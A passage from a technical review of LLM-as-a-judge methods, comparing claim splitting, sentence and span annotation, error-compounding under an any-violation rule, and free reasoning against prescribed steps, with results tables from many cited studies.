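The label "partially supported" is debatable for the Harbour Bridge answer, which correctly answers the question. To see how much this choice matters, one author labelled 60 rows by factual correctness. These labels matched the gold labels on all 40 rows from TruthfulQA and QAMPARI but on only 11 of the 20 from ASQA. In all nine disagreements, the gold label was "partially supported" and the author chose "supported". For example, one candidate correctly gives the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but leaves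 out the date Congress passed it.

Switching from the original gold labels to the author's labels reversed the ranking of the prompts. The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right, with the score against the original labels before the arrow and the score against the author's labels after it.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
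| Holistic rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

The differences range from one to nine rows, there was only one annotator, and Zhang does not claim that the annotator was blind to the original labels. Still, the check shows that no prompt is best for every purpose. Splitting the candidate answer suits a judge that should reject only false statements, while splitting the reference answer suits one that should also reject incomplete answers.

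Splitting the reference may also make a judge too strict with ordinary answers. Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 write 100 answers to ASQA questions and tested each in full and in a supposedly shortened form. When GPT-4.1 split the reference, it recognised 75% of the shortened answers as incomplete but accepted only 23% of the full ones. With the rubric, it recognised 49% of the shortened answers as incomplete and accepted 64% of the full ones, giving a higher overall accuracy (56.5% against 49%). A stricter default would produce this trade-off. The labels are unreliable, though, because a full answer may not cover the whole reference and 25 of the shortened answers were not actually shorter.

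### The verdict comes before the claims

The instruction in the main splitting prompt is to break the candidate into claims and then produce a verdict. The output format reverses this order, as in the earlier example from the study's revised version, *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. In all four designs, the JSON object begins with the verdict and a score, and the claim lists come later.

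Zhang's experiment therefore tests the effect of instructing a judge to split an answer into claims, but it may not test the effect of writing the annotation before the verdict. Zhang's prompts resemble the label-only prompts of Piergentili and colleagues in this respect. The choice of prompt still had a large effect, so an instruction can change what a judge attends to even if the annotation comes too late to inform the verdict.

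Some judges may have listed claims earlier. Zhang points out that the format does not restrict a model's hidden reasoning. About 23% of the outputs from splitting the candidate and 31% of those from splitting the reference also had text outside the JSON object, which could be a list of claims or just formatting marks.

A rerun could move the claim lists ahead of the verdict and leave the rest of each prompt unchanged, preferably with hidden reasoning turned off. Splitting the reference should then work better if the list of missing claims guides the verdict. Splitting the candidate might work worse on ASQA, because a complete list of supported claims would make the judge more likely to answer "supported". If neither result changed, the lists would probably be explanations with little influence on the label. The existing outputs could already be used to count how often a verdict contradicts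 its list, for example when the judge lists a missing claim but answers "supported".

### Sentence labels before the verdict

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of putting annotation before the verdict. Its judges decide whether a document supports a long answer, and a single violation is enough to fail the answer. The researchers tried seven prompts on about 400 human-labeled answers, most of which were accurate.

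With one prompt, the judge assesses the whole answer after the phrase "Let's think step-by-step". With another, it writes out each sentence, labels it accurate or inaccurate, and then gives a final verdict. The second prompt does annotate before judging, although it splits the answer into sentences rather than atomic claims. In the table, results for the whole-answer prompt come before each arrow and results for the sentence-by-sentence prompt come after it. Discrimination (d′) was calculated for this report from the published error rates.

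| Judge | Inaccurate answers caught (%) | Accurate answers passed (%) | d′ | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.4 → 54.8 | 93.3 → 88.7 | 0.90 → 1.33 | 61.9 → 70.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 → 12.9 | 95.9 → 98.5 | 0.08 → 1.05 | 48.8 → 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 → 12.9 | 98.8 → 96.8 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 51.5 → 55.4 |

Macro-F1 rose for all three judges. Claude and Gemini also seem to have become better at telling the classes apart, while GPT-4o only became stricter. The test set has only about 62 inaccurate answers, so each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Even with sentence labels, Gemini and GPT-4o passed 87% of the inaccurate answers.

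Gemini and GPT-4o did much better with a stricter prompt that also requires a reason for each sentence's label, and an excerpt from the document when it supports or contradicts the sentence. The output has no overall verdict, so one has to be derived from the sentence labels. Gemini caught 44% of the inaccurate answers and GPT-4o caught 68%, and d′ was about 1.4 or 1.5 for both. But the same prompt made Claude reject 35% of the accurate answers, and Claude's macro-F1 fell to 56%, below its result with the whole-answer prompt.

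The successor benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), did not repeat this comparison. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as judges with the earlier prompt and a slightly modified version of it, so it does not show whether newer models still gain from labelling sentences first.

### Claims with evidence attached

In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested smaller units and separated the effect of splitting from the effect of finding evidence. Their judge splits a statement into claims and looks in the source for a phrase that supports or contradicts each one. If it finds neither, it marks the claim as neutral. The verdict comes last and is "supported" only if every claim is supported. In the baseline, the judge reasons without these instructions.

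Eight models judged 500 statements from each of three datasets, half of them supported and half not. The full procedure was more accurate in 19 of the 24 comparisons. The average gain was 5.1 points on ClaimVerify (sentences from generative search engines), 2.3 on LFQA (long answers to questions) and 1.2 on TofuEval (summaries of interviews). But on TofuEval, all four models without special reasoning training did worse with the full procedure, by up to 7.2 points. The four reasoning models all improved there, and their gain across the three datasets averaged 3.8 points, about twice that of the other models.

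A smaller test with 100 statements per dataset added the steps one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy of all eight models in per cent.

| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.00 | 82.62 | 68.75 | 74.1 |
| Split, then label each claim supported or not | 71.12 | 80.50 | 68.25 | 73.3 |
| Also distinguish contradicted from neutral claims | 73.12 | 79.50 | 72.25 | 75.0 |
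| Also quote evidence | 74.50 | 83.12 | 71.62 | 76.4 |

Splitting answers into claims helped only when the judge also had to examine the source more closely. In a sample of the reasoning from two models, Eliav and colleagues found that the full procedure raised the share of claims with correctly identified evidence from about 70% to at least 97%. This fits the idea that annotation helps by forcing the judge to search, though here it has to search the source as well as the statement.

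The gain of 2.3 points over the baseline is modest given 100 statements per dataset. Eliav and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better discrimination and how much from a changed default. The full procedure also uses significantly more tokens.

### Checking each claim separately

Many fact-checking systems split a statement into claims and check each claim in a separate call. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared this with checking the whole statement at once and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy and mixed results for specialised fact-checking models. Statements typically contained two to four claims, so the separate checks took two to four times as much time and money.

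In principle, checking each part of a statement separately should help when the statement is mostly true. *CREDENCE* (2026), which tested a Qwen3 8B checker with and without splitting, explains that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third. A separate check isolates the contradicted part, but the rule that combines the results must then let that one contradiction count against the whole claim. *CREDENCE* describes its rule as an any-violation rule in one place and as a majority vote in another, which would let the two true parts outvote the false one.

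The benefit of splitting a claim may depend on having separate evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 6.3 points and balanced accuracy by 4.9 on the PHEMEPlus dataset when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence beside every sub-claim made almost no difference. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, adding sub-claims without labels or evidence of their own lowered macro-F1 by 6.7 points.

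Splitting a claim into questions can also distract the model that verifies it. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split numerical claims into yes-or-no questions and found that verification got worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. Splitting also added little because sampling several lines of reasoning already covered the different aspects of a claim.

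How finely a system splits answers can also affect which label it tends to give. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a method averaging 1.66 sub-claims per answer seemed to favour the label "supported", and that splitting too finely may add noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model specially trained to split answers had the best overall result, with a balanced accuracy of 71.4% across six settings. The rival methods also split the text, so this result is evidence that splitting well helps, but it doesn't show that splitting is better than not splitting.

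*The Warrant Gap* (2026) included direct prompting as a baseline. Judging atomic claims gave similar accuracy, but a fixed form with slots for who, what, when, where, why and how did worse on short claims. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, cautions that claim-level results are not directly interchangeable when the splitting methods differ.

Even a careful split can change what a statement means. Eliav and colleagues describe a source that mentions two women called Ann Jansson, one a former footballer and the other a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A statement that the footballer won the medal splits into "Ann Jansson is a Swedish former footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships". The source supports each claim, but the original statement is false. The full procedure also tells the judge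 to check combinations of claims, but the models never found a contradiction this way in the sample the researchers read. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split.

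## How well models mark spans, and how their errors reach the verdict

Models often mark spans inaccurately. Under the any-violation rule, a misplaced boundary usually has little effect on the verdict, but a false mark can make it wrong, especially in a long text.

### Three ways to point to a span

A generative model has no built-in way to refer to a place in its input, so it has to describe the place in its output. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the existing methods into three families. In the clause "each brought his own laptop", a judge could mark "his" as masculine in any of these ways:

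| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Tagging the whole text | `each brought <M>his</M> own laptop` |
| Giving positions | `[13:16] = M` |
| Copying the words | `{"text": "his", "label": "M"}` |

Tagging requires a model to copy the entire text exactly, but models tend to correct typos, capital letters and even factual errors as they copy. Character positions are unreliable because a model processes tokens, not characters, and can only guess that "his" begins at character 13. Copying only the marked words involves less text, but models may still correct them, and the copy is ambiguous if the words occur more than once. Piergentili and colleagues used this last method for gendered phrases.

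The methods also differ in output length. Semin and colleagues' formulas give roughly 310 characters for tagging, 110 for copying and 40 for positions on a typical text in their translation data, which has 250 characters and about two errors.

Their own method, LogitMatch, prevents copying errors by restricting what the model can write. The model writes the JSON around each span freely, but the copied words must start with a token from the input. After that, the model can only continue with the next token of the input or close the quotation, so the span is always a continuous stretch of the judged text. LogitMatch needs the model's token scores, so it works on locally run models but not on GPT-5-mini. It also can't distinguish between identical passages unless the model adds an occurrence number.

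Semin and colleagues compared the methods on finding named entities, grammatical errors and translation errors, and on an artificial task in which the model looks up word patterns that occur several times. The table gives the F1 score in per cent for Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned off. A span counts as correct only if its category is also right.

| Method | Named entities | Grammatical errors | Translation errors | Pattern lookup |
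|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Positions | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Positions, with numbers inserted in the input | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Copying | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Copying, with occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch, with occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

Tagging was the most consistent method across models and tasks, and plain positions did badly everywhere. LogitMatch helped most with grammatical errors, where the input has unusual spacing around punctuation that models tend to tidy up. Semin and colleagues also report an improvement on named entities, where the input has the same spacing, but of the four open models only Gemma 4 31B improved, and the other three did slightly worse.

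The choice of format matters much less for translation errors, the closest of the four tasks to judging. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model overall, reached 88.9% on named entities with tags but only 14.2% on translation errors, so deciding what counts as an error is evidently harder than marking where it is.

Enforcing a JSON schema did not always help. Without one, models sometimes reasoned spontaneously before writing the list, which could improve their answers.

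### Precision, recall and F1 for spans

To score spans, researchers usually count characters. Let P be the set of characters that the model marked and G the set that the human annotator marked. Then:

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The strict version counts a shared character only if both sides gave it the same category, while the lenient version ignores categories.

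Suppose the gold span is "his" and the judge marks "his own laptop". Only three of the 14 marked characters are correct, so precision is 0.21, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.35. But the longer span supports the right verdict, GENDERED, as well as the gold span would.

### How closely model spans match human ones

In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had six models mark factual errors in texts generated from data, translation errors, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators. On the texts generated from data, DeepSeek-R1 70B had an F1 of 0.23 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.18. But the human annotators, crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, also agreed poorly with each other, and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.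 Marking 1,000 texts cost about $3.60 with o3-mini and $500 with crowdworkers.

A model's mark can be correct even if it doesn't match a human's. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 model marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% correct, compared with 45.3% of 108 human marks. The model marks they judged correct shared only 24% of their characters with human marks of the same category, and 51% with human marks of any category, so the annotators had often missed a real error or marked it differently. The sample included equal numbers of marks from each category, so these percentages are not overall error rates.

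*Real-World Summarization* (2025) also found low agreement between people. Agreement between two groups of annotators was 0.199 by strict F1 and 0.340 by lenient F1. GPT-4o scored 0.092 and 0.192 against one of the groups. That group made 176 marks, GPT-4o made 258, and Gemma 3 made 85. Under the any-violation rule, such differences in the number of marks would matter more than the marks' exact boundaries.

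Professional annotators provide a better standard. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists marked errors in 225 machine-translated benchmark questions, 25 in each of nine languages. Against their annotations, GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.23 for Mistral Large, 0.15 for GPT-4o mini and 0.13 for Llama 4. GPT-5.2's recall was 0.44, so it left more than half of the human spans unmatched. The test of boundaries was loose, since two spans counted as a match if they shared at least 80% of the shorter one. Each language had only one annotator, so it is unclear how well two professionals would have agreed.

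Thellmann and colleagues also tested the three weaker models on 1,407 sentences that each contain one known error. They first required an exact match, then also accepted spans that contained the error plus up to three extra tokens on either side. On errors of meaning, this raised Mistral Large's F1 from 0.34 to 0.60 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.21 to 0.48, so many of the spans first counted as wrong did contain the error but were slightly too long. Even with the extra tokens allowed, Mistral Large missed 29% of the errors.

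The largest of these comparisons is *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which combines 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people marked hallucinations, meaning passages that are false or unsupported by the evidence. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning enabled, had an average F1 of 0.498 for spans and 0.691 for whole sentences. Its marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human spans (74.9%), but they were often too long (by 23 words on average) or too short (by 31 words on average).

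Some of the 2,524 untouched spans may not be hallucinations. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify them, and it attributed 64% to human annotators' errors. If that is right, the detector missed about 11% of the real hallucinations rather than 25%. However, no expert verified this classification, and Huang and Lane did not check for annotator errors among the spans the detector found.

People seem to agree more on whether an answer contains an error than on what type of error it is. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, experts and reviewers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but 0.80 on its detailed type. Their character-level F1 for the spans was 0.88, far higher than in the other studies, perhaps because the reviewers checked existing annotations rather than marking the text themselves.

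### When a rough span is enough

A yes-or-no verdict under the any-violation rule is right if the judge makes at least one mark in a text with a violation and none in a text without one. A mark can be ten words too long, or even on the wrong phrase, without changing the verdict.

The performance analysis by Thellmann and colleagues suggests that rough marks can still be useful. They reduced each model's marks to whether a translation contained any error, then tested whether this predicted how well eight other language models answered the translated question. Those eight models were 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one marked error. The drop was similar for all four marking models, although their span F1 ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. The analysis controlled for whether the answering model could answer the English original, but the result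 is still a correlation, and the analysis did not compare the yes-or-no labels with human ones.

Span boundaries matter when they change the label of a phrase. A judge that marks only "docente" in the Spanish "una docente" (a female teacher) may label the phrase N (neutral) and pass a gendered translation. A span that covers two people can also cause errors, because it can take only one label.

### How errors add up

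Suppose that a text has n harmless phrases and that the judge wrongly flags each one with probability f, independently of the others. The judge leaves all of them alone with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so it wrongly fails a clean text with probability

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives a realistic value for f. Its judge checks each task against short true-or-false criteria. Measured against human annotations, the judge wrongly failed 16 of 202 criteria that the agent had met (7.9%) and wrongly passed 12 of 76 that it had not (15.8%). The sample was stratified by the judge's verdict, so the rates in ordinary use may differ. The table includes that value of f and two others.

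| False flags per phrase (f) | 5 phrases | 10 phrases | 20 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 7.9% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

If one flagged phrase fails a text and errors are independent, a judge that correctly clears 95% of harmless phrases will wrongly fail about 40% of clean texts with ten phrases. ShellBench did not compare grades for whole tasks, so it does not show whether its judge's errors accumulate this way.

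By contrast, the chance of missing every violation falls as the number of violations grows. If the judge misses each of k violations with probability m, it misses all of them with probability mᵏ. For m = 0.158, that is 15.8% with one violation, 2.5% with two and 0.4% with three. Wrong passes are therefore most likely for texts with a single violation, and clean texts are more likely to fail wrongly as they get longer.

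A text with violations passes only if the judge misses every violation and also flags no harmless phrase. It therefore fails with probability

H = 1 − mᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ

Some of these correct failures are accidental, because a false flag can make up for a missed violation. The difference between the two rates is

H − F = (1 − f)ⁿ(1 − mᵏ)

The difference a judge measures between two systems is the true difference multiplied by this factor. With f = 0.05, m = 0.2 and one violation, the factor is 0.62 for a text with five harmless phrases, 0.48 with ten and 0.29 with twenty. A judge that labels phrases equally well in short and long texts can therefore be much less useful on the long ones.

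When GPT-4o saw only the translation and marked phrases in it, it wrongly failed 25.8% of the gender-neutral Italian human translations. By these formulas, a false-flag rate of 5.8% per phrase would be enough to cause this if each translation had five phrases about people.

The same judge wrongly passed 5.7% of the gendered human translations but 47.4% of the gendered machine translations. The human translations contain an average of 2.5 to 2.9 gendered words, depending on the language. If the judge missed each gendered word 35% of the time, it would pass about 6% of translations with 2.7 gendered words, but 35% of those with one. A difference in the number of gendered words could therefore explain much of the gap.

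Published span scores rarely reveal f. Precision alone doesn't determine f, because precision also depends on how common the errors are. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026), a Llama 8B model trained to copy out hallucinated spans had 45.0% precision and 35.6% recall on answers to questions. A smaller model, which flags words it cannot predict from the source, had similar precision (40.9%) but 82.7% recall. Since hallucinations make up 5.4% of the text, these figures imply that the Llama model flagged about 2.5% of the correct characters and the smaller model about 6.8%. Comparisons of annotating judges should report these rates directly, preferably per phrase.

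### What correlated errors change

The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it treats every grammatically feminine noun as revealing a woman, it will make the same mistake with "víctima" and "persona". Such correlated errors concentrate false flags in fewer texts. In the extreme case, the judge flags either all of a text's harmless phrases or none, and the chance of wrongly failing the text is f, the false-flag rate per phrase. If false flags never occurred together, the chance would be f times the number of harmless phrases, up to a maximum of 1. For ten phrases and f = 0.05, the chance ranges from 5% to 50%, and is 40% if errors are independent.

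When a judge's misses are correlated, more texts with violations get through. With m = 0.2 and three violations per text, independent misses let 0.8% of texts through. Now suppose half of the texts are easy and the judge misses nothing in them, while in the other half it misses 40% of violations. The average miss rate is still 20%, but 3.2% of texts get through. If the judge always misses either all three violations or none, 20% of texts get through.

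Errors can also be correlated across texts, which makes it harder to compare systems. A judge that misreads one common noun will penalise any translation system that prefers that noun, and a larger test set won't correct this. Thellmann and colleagues describe a similar source of error in English benchmark questions, some of which contain oddities that can survive translation. A single oddity can then cause false marks in several languages. About 14% of Mistral Large's error marks fell on passages with these oddities, compared with 8% of the professionals' marks.

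Training can also make a detector mark too much or too little. One detector in SHAM-Bench was trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained a hallucination, and it marked hallucinations far too often in datasets where they are rare. Qwen3 4B overmarked without any such training. On texts with no hallucinations, its average F1 was 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. If a clean text scores 1 when left unmarked and 0 otherwise, as is usual, the model marked something in about 87% of clean texts without reasoning and about a third with it. An any-violation rule would fail all of those texts.

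### Verdicts by rule and verdicts by the model

Code can compute the verdict from the marks, or the model can write the verdict after making them. Code that applies a fixed rule is predictable, and each failure can be traced to a mark, but every false mark counts in full. A model writing the verdict can disregard a mark it now judges to be wrong, but it can also disregard a correct one.

Whether it is better to apply the rule or let the model disregard some of its marks depends on how well the model can tell false marks from correct ones. Under the rule, a judge with f = 0.05 and m = 0.2 wrongly fails 40% of clean texts with ten phrases. If it disregarded half of its false marks when writing the verdict, that rate would fall to 22%. If it also disregarded a tenth of its correct marks, the chance of overlooking a violation would rise from 20% to 28%. Whether this is an improvement overall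 depends on how many texts contain violations and which mistake is worse.

Few studies have measured how often the two kinds of verdict differ. In the translation experiment with QwQ, average agreement with human scores was almost the same whether code or the model computed the score. In Xu's fact-checking experiment, by contrast, most of GPT-5.6 Terra's wrong one-sided verdicts contradicted its own list.

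Marks and verdict also diverge in mathematics grading. In two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. *RealMath-Eval* attributes this more to a failure to apply the grading rules as the experts did than to poor error detection. For gender-neutral translation, the disagreement rate is still unknown.

Kasner and colleagues required the models to explain each mark before quoting the span. GPT-4o sometimes explained that a passage agreed with the data, then marked it as an error. The format may be partly responsible, because once a model has started an entry in a list of errors, it has to complete it.

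### Hallucination verdicts with and without span marking

*Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) studied a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to list the unsupported passages in an answer. By rule, an answer is not fully supported if the list has any entries. The model's first real choice in the JSON output is whether to close the list immediately or open an entry, so the verdict is settled before the model quotes any passage.

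Gong and Chen therefore supplied the fixed opening of the output and let the model generate just one token. On 2,015 reports by coding agents, this gave an F1 of 83.43% for detecting unsupported reports, compared with 83.41% for the full lists, and took 85% less processing time. The spans could affect the verdict only when none of the quoted passages matched the report, in which case the official scoring program cancels the alarm. This happened in two of the 2,015 cases.

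A judge that lists only errors may thus be giving a label-only verdict in another format, unless it reasons before starting the list. The lists of gendered phrases, by contrast, also include neutral phrases, so the judge can start an entry and consider the phrase before choosing M, F or N. A prompt for detecting hallucinations could allow this too by asking the judge to list every factual passage and label each one supported or unsupported.

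Gong and Chen also gave the same model the same definitions and evidence but asked only for true or false. On 1,026 answers, 715 of which contained unsupported passages, the list format had an F1 of 94.36% and the true-or-false format had 92.04%. The rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and a negative c means the judge is biased towards "unsupported".

| Output | Unsupported answers caught (%) | Supported answers passed (%) | d′ | c |
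|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an error list | 94.7 | 86.2 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| True or false | 88.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Discrimination was about the same, given that each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The list format mainly made the model more likely to report an error, which helps when 70% of the answers contain one. The comparison also favours the list format because the model had learned to write lists and the answers came from a dataset that may have been in its training data.

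This is the closest available comparison of hallucination verdicts with and without a span format, but it does not test whether marking spans first helps, because the verdict comes before the spans in both conditions. The experiments that put annotation first used sentences or, in Eliav and colleagues' work, claims with quoted evidence. No one appears to have published an equivalent test for spans on a 2026 general-purpose model.

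## Whether ordinary reasoning does the same job

Most current models can write a chain of thought before answering, so a judge can now reason in its own way instead of following prescribed annotation steps. This free reasoning often improves verdicts, but the gain depends on the task. The few direct comparisons between free reasoning and prescribed steps have produced conflicting results.

For the sentence about the new teachers and "his own laptop", a judge could produce any of these outputs:

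| What the judge writes | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | GENDERED |
| Free explanation, then verdict | Most of the sentence reveals no gender, but "his" presents one teacher as a man. GENDERED |
| Prescribed annotation, then verdict | The new teachers: N; the head of the school: N; each: N; his: M. GENDERED |

The gender-neutral translation study compared prescribed annotation with bare verdicts, while the fact-checking experiments by Jacovi and colleagues and by Eliav and colleagues compared it with free reasoning. For marked spans, no published study seems to test all three outputs on the same texts.

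### What free reasoning adds to a bare verdict

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges. These models have a thinking mode, which adds a chain of thought before the answer. The judges picked the better response in pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in per cent and, in the last column, its computation relative to the plain prompt.

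| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| With seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| With a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Plain, thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

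Thinking also raised the mean by about ten points for the two smaller models, from 52.0% to 62.0% and from 67.6% to 77.9%. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, the average score was 84.45 with thinking and 75.57 without.

Safety was the exception, where the 4B and 1.7B models did better with a rubric than with thinking, the 1.7B model by 13 points. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety verdicts depend on a policy with specific criteria, which the rubric spells out. GENDERED also has a written definition, so clear rules may matter as much as reasoning for that label. The main results do not include a thinking judge with a rubric, so they don't show whether the two gains add together.

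Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made similar comparisons on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with maths and code, and made little difference or did harm with safety and factual knowledge. In individual cases, it helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps and hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

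Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, seem to contradict this. They had 13 small judges mark solutions as correct or incorrect, either in at most 10 tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with the quick verdict on maths, while eight were more accurate with reasoning on general tasks. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with reasoning.

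The likely explanation is that these judges were given the correct answer, so judging maths mostly meant comparing two numbers. The quick prompt also told them to look only at the final answer, the only thing the gold label depended on. Deciding whether a Spanish participle describes a person is more like the pronoun task, so there is reason to expect free reasoning to help with gender-neutral translation.

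Asking a model to reason step by step has had inconsistent effects on how accurately it judges factual statements. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.5% on the first and from 60.2% to 62.1% on the second, but fell from 63.7% to 60.8% on the third. The changes went in the same directions when the prompt included worked examples.

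Newer commercial models do not always benefit from thinking either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested had a lower F1 with thinking than without it at detecting attempts to manipulate a chatbot. However, the Claude and Gemini models had only 1,024 tokens for thinking, and the GPT models ran at low effort.

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a judge checks the right thing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a source influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. A source with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as one with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off. Requiring the model to check each figure might work better, because the models evidently did not do so unprompted.

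### Explaining before the verdict, after it or not at all

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the effect of not letting a judge explain itself. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. One measure is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts conflict. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking.

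Normally the judge explains its choice before giving the verdict. When asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent. In the easy set, where the answers come from six models of different strength, explanations helped both strong and weak judges. In the hard set, where all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing explanations made Qwen3 30B 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few others held steady or improved.

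Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation more, but their scores make this less clear. With explanations, DeepSeek-V3 gave conflicting verdicts on 46.7% of the hard pairs, compared with 41.3% for Qwen3 30B. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore have lost little without explanations because they were not helping it much.

SAGE also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both of its measures. Among the 13 judges tested, though, less consistent judges tended to make more errors against gold labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.89.

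More reasoning effort also made gpt-oss-120b more consistent. Judges gave about 16% fewer conflicting verdicts when they wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next. A fixed list of things to mark could also prevent this, but the study did not test one.

These experiments remove the explanation instead of moving it after the verdict. Older tests that did vary the order mostly used models that are now obsolete. In one of them, a version of GPT-4 gave much higher scores when it stated its reasons first. More recent evidence doesn't clearly favour explaining first, since free-form critiques often worked better after the verdict in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

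Training experiments give more support to reasoning first. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to rate stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. They sampled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and kept only examples whose final rating matched the human one. Average rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.197 to 0.281 when they trained the model to write this reasoning before the rating, but was 0.191 when they trained it to write the rating alone. The two versions also differed in that the researchers trained a separate model for each task with reasoning, but a single model for all tasks without it.

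### Prescribed steps against free reasoning

Some fact-checking results favour prescribed steps. Labelling each sentence doubled the share of inaccurate answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught, and splitting answers into claims with quoted evidence helped reasoning models most. Prescribed steps can therefore still help a model that already reasons freely.

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (*SESSE*, 2026) had less success with prescribed questions. Their method first runs a judge on 1,985 labelled RewardBench pairs and collects its mistakes. The judge turns these mistakes into questions of the form "If this condition applies, which response is better in this respect?", and software sorts the questions into 25 groups. For each new pair, the judge selects the relevant groups and answers every question in them with A, B or "not applicable". The response with more votes wins.

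The baseline is the same judge with a single chain of thought and verdict. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the pairs where the votes were not tied.

| Judge | Free reasoning | SESSE | Pairs with tied votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 82.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 21.3 |

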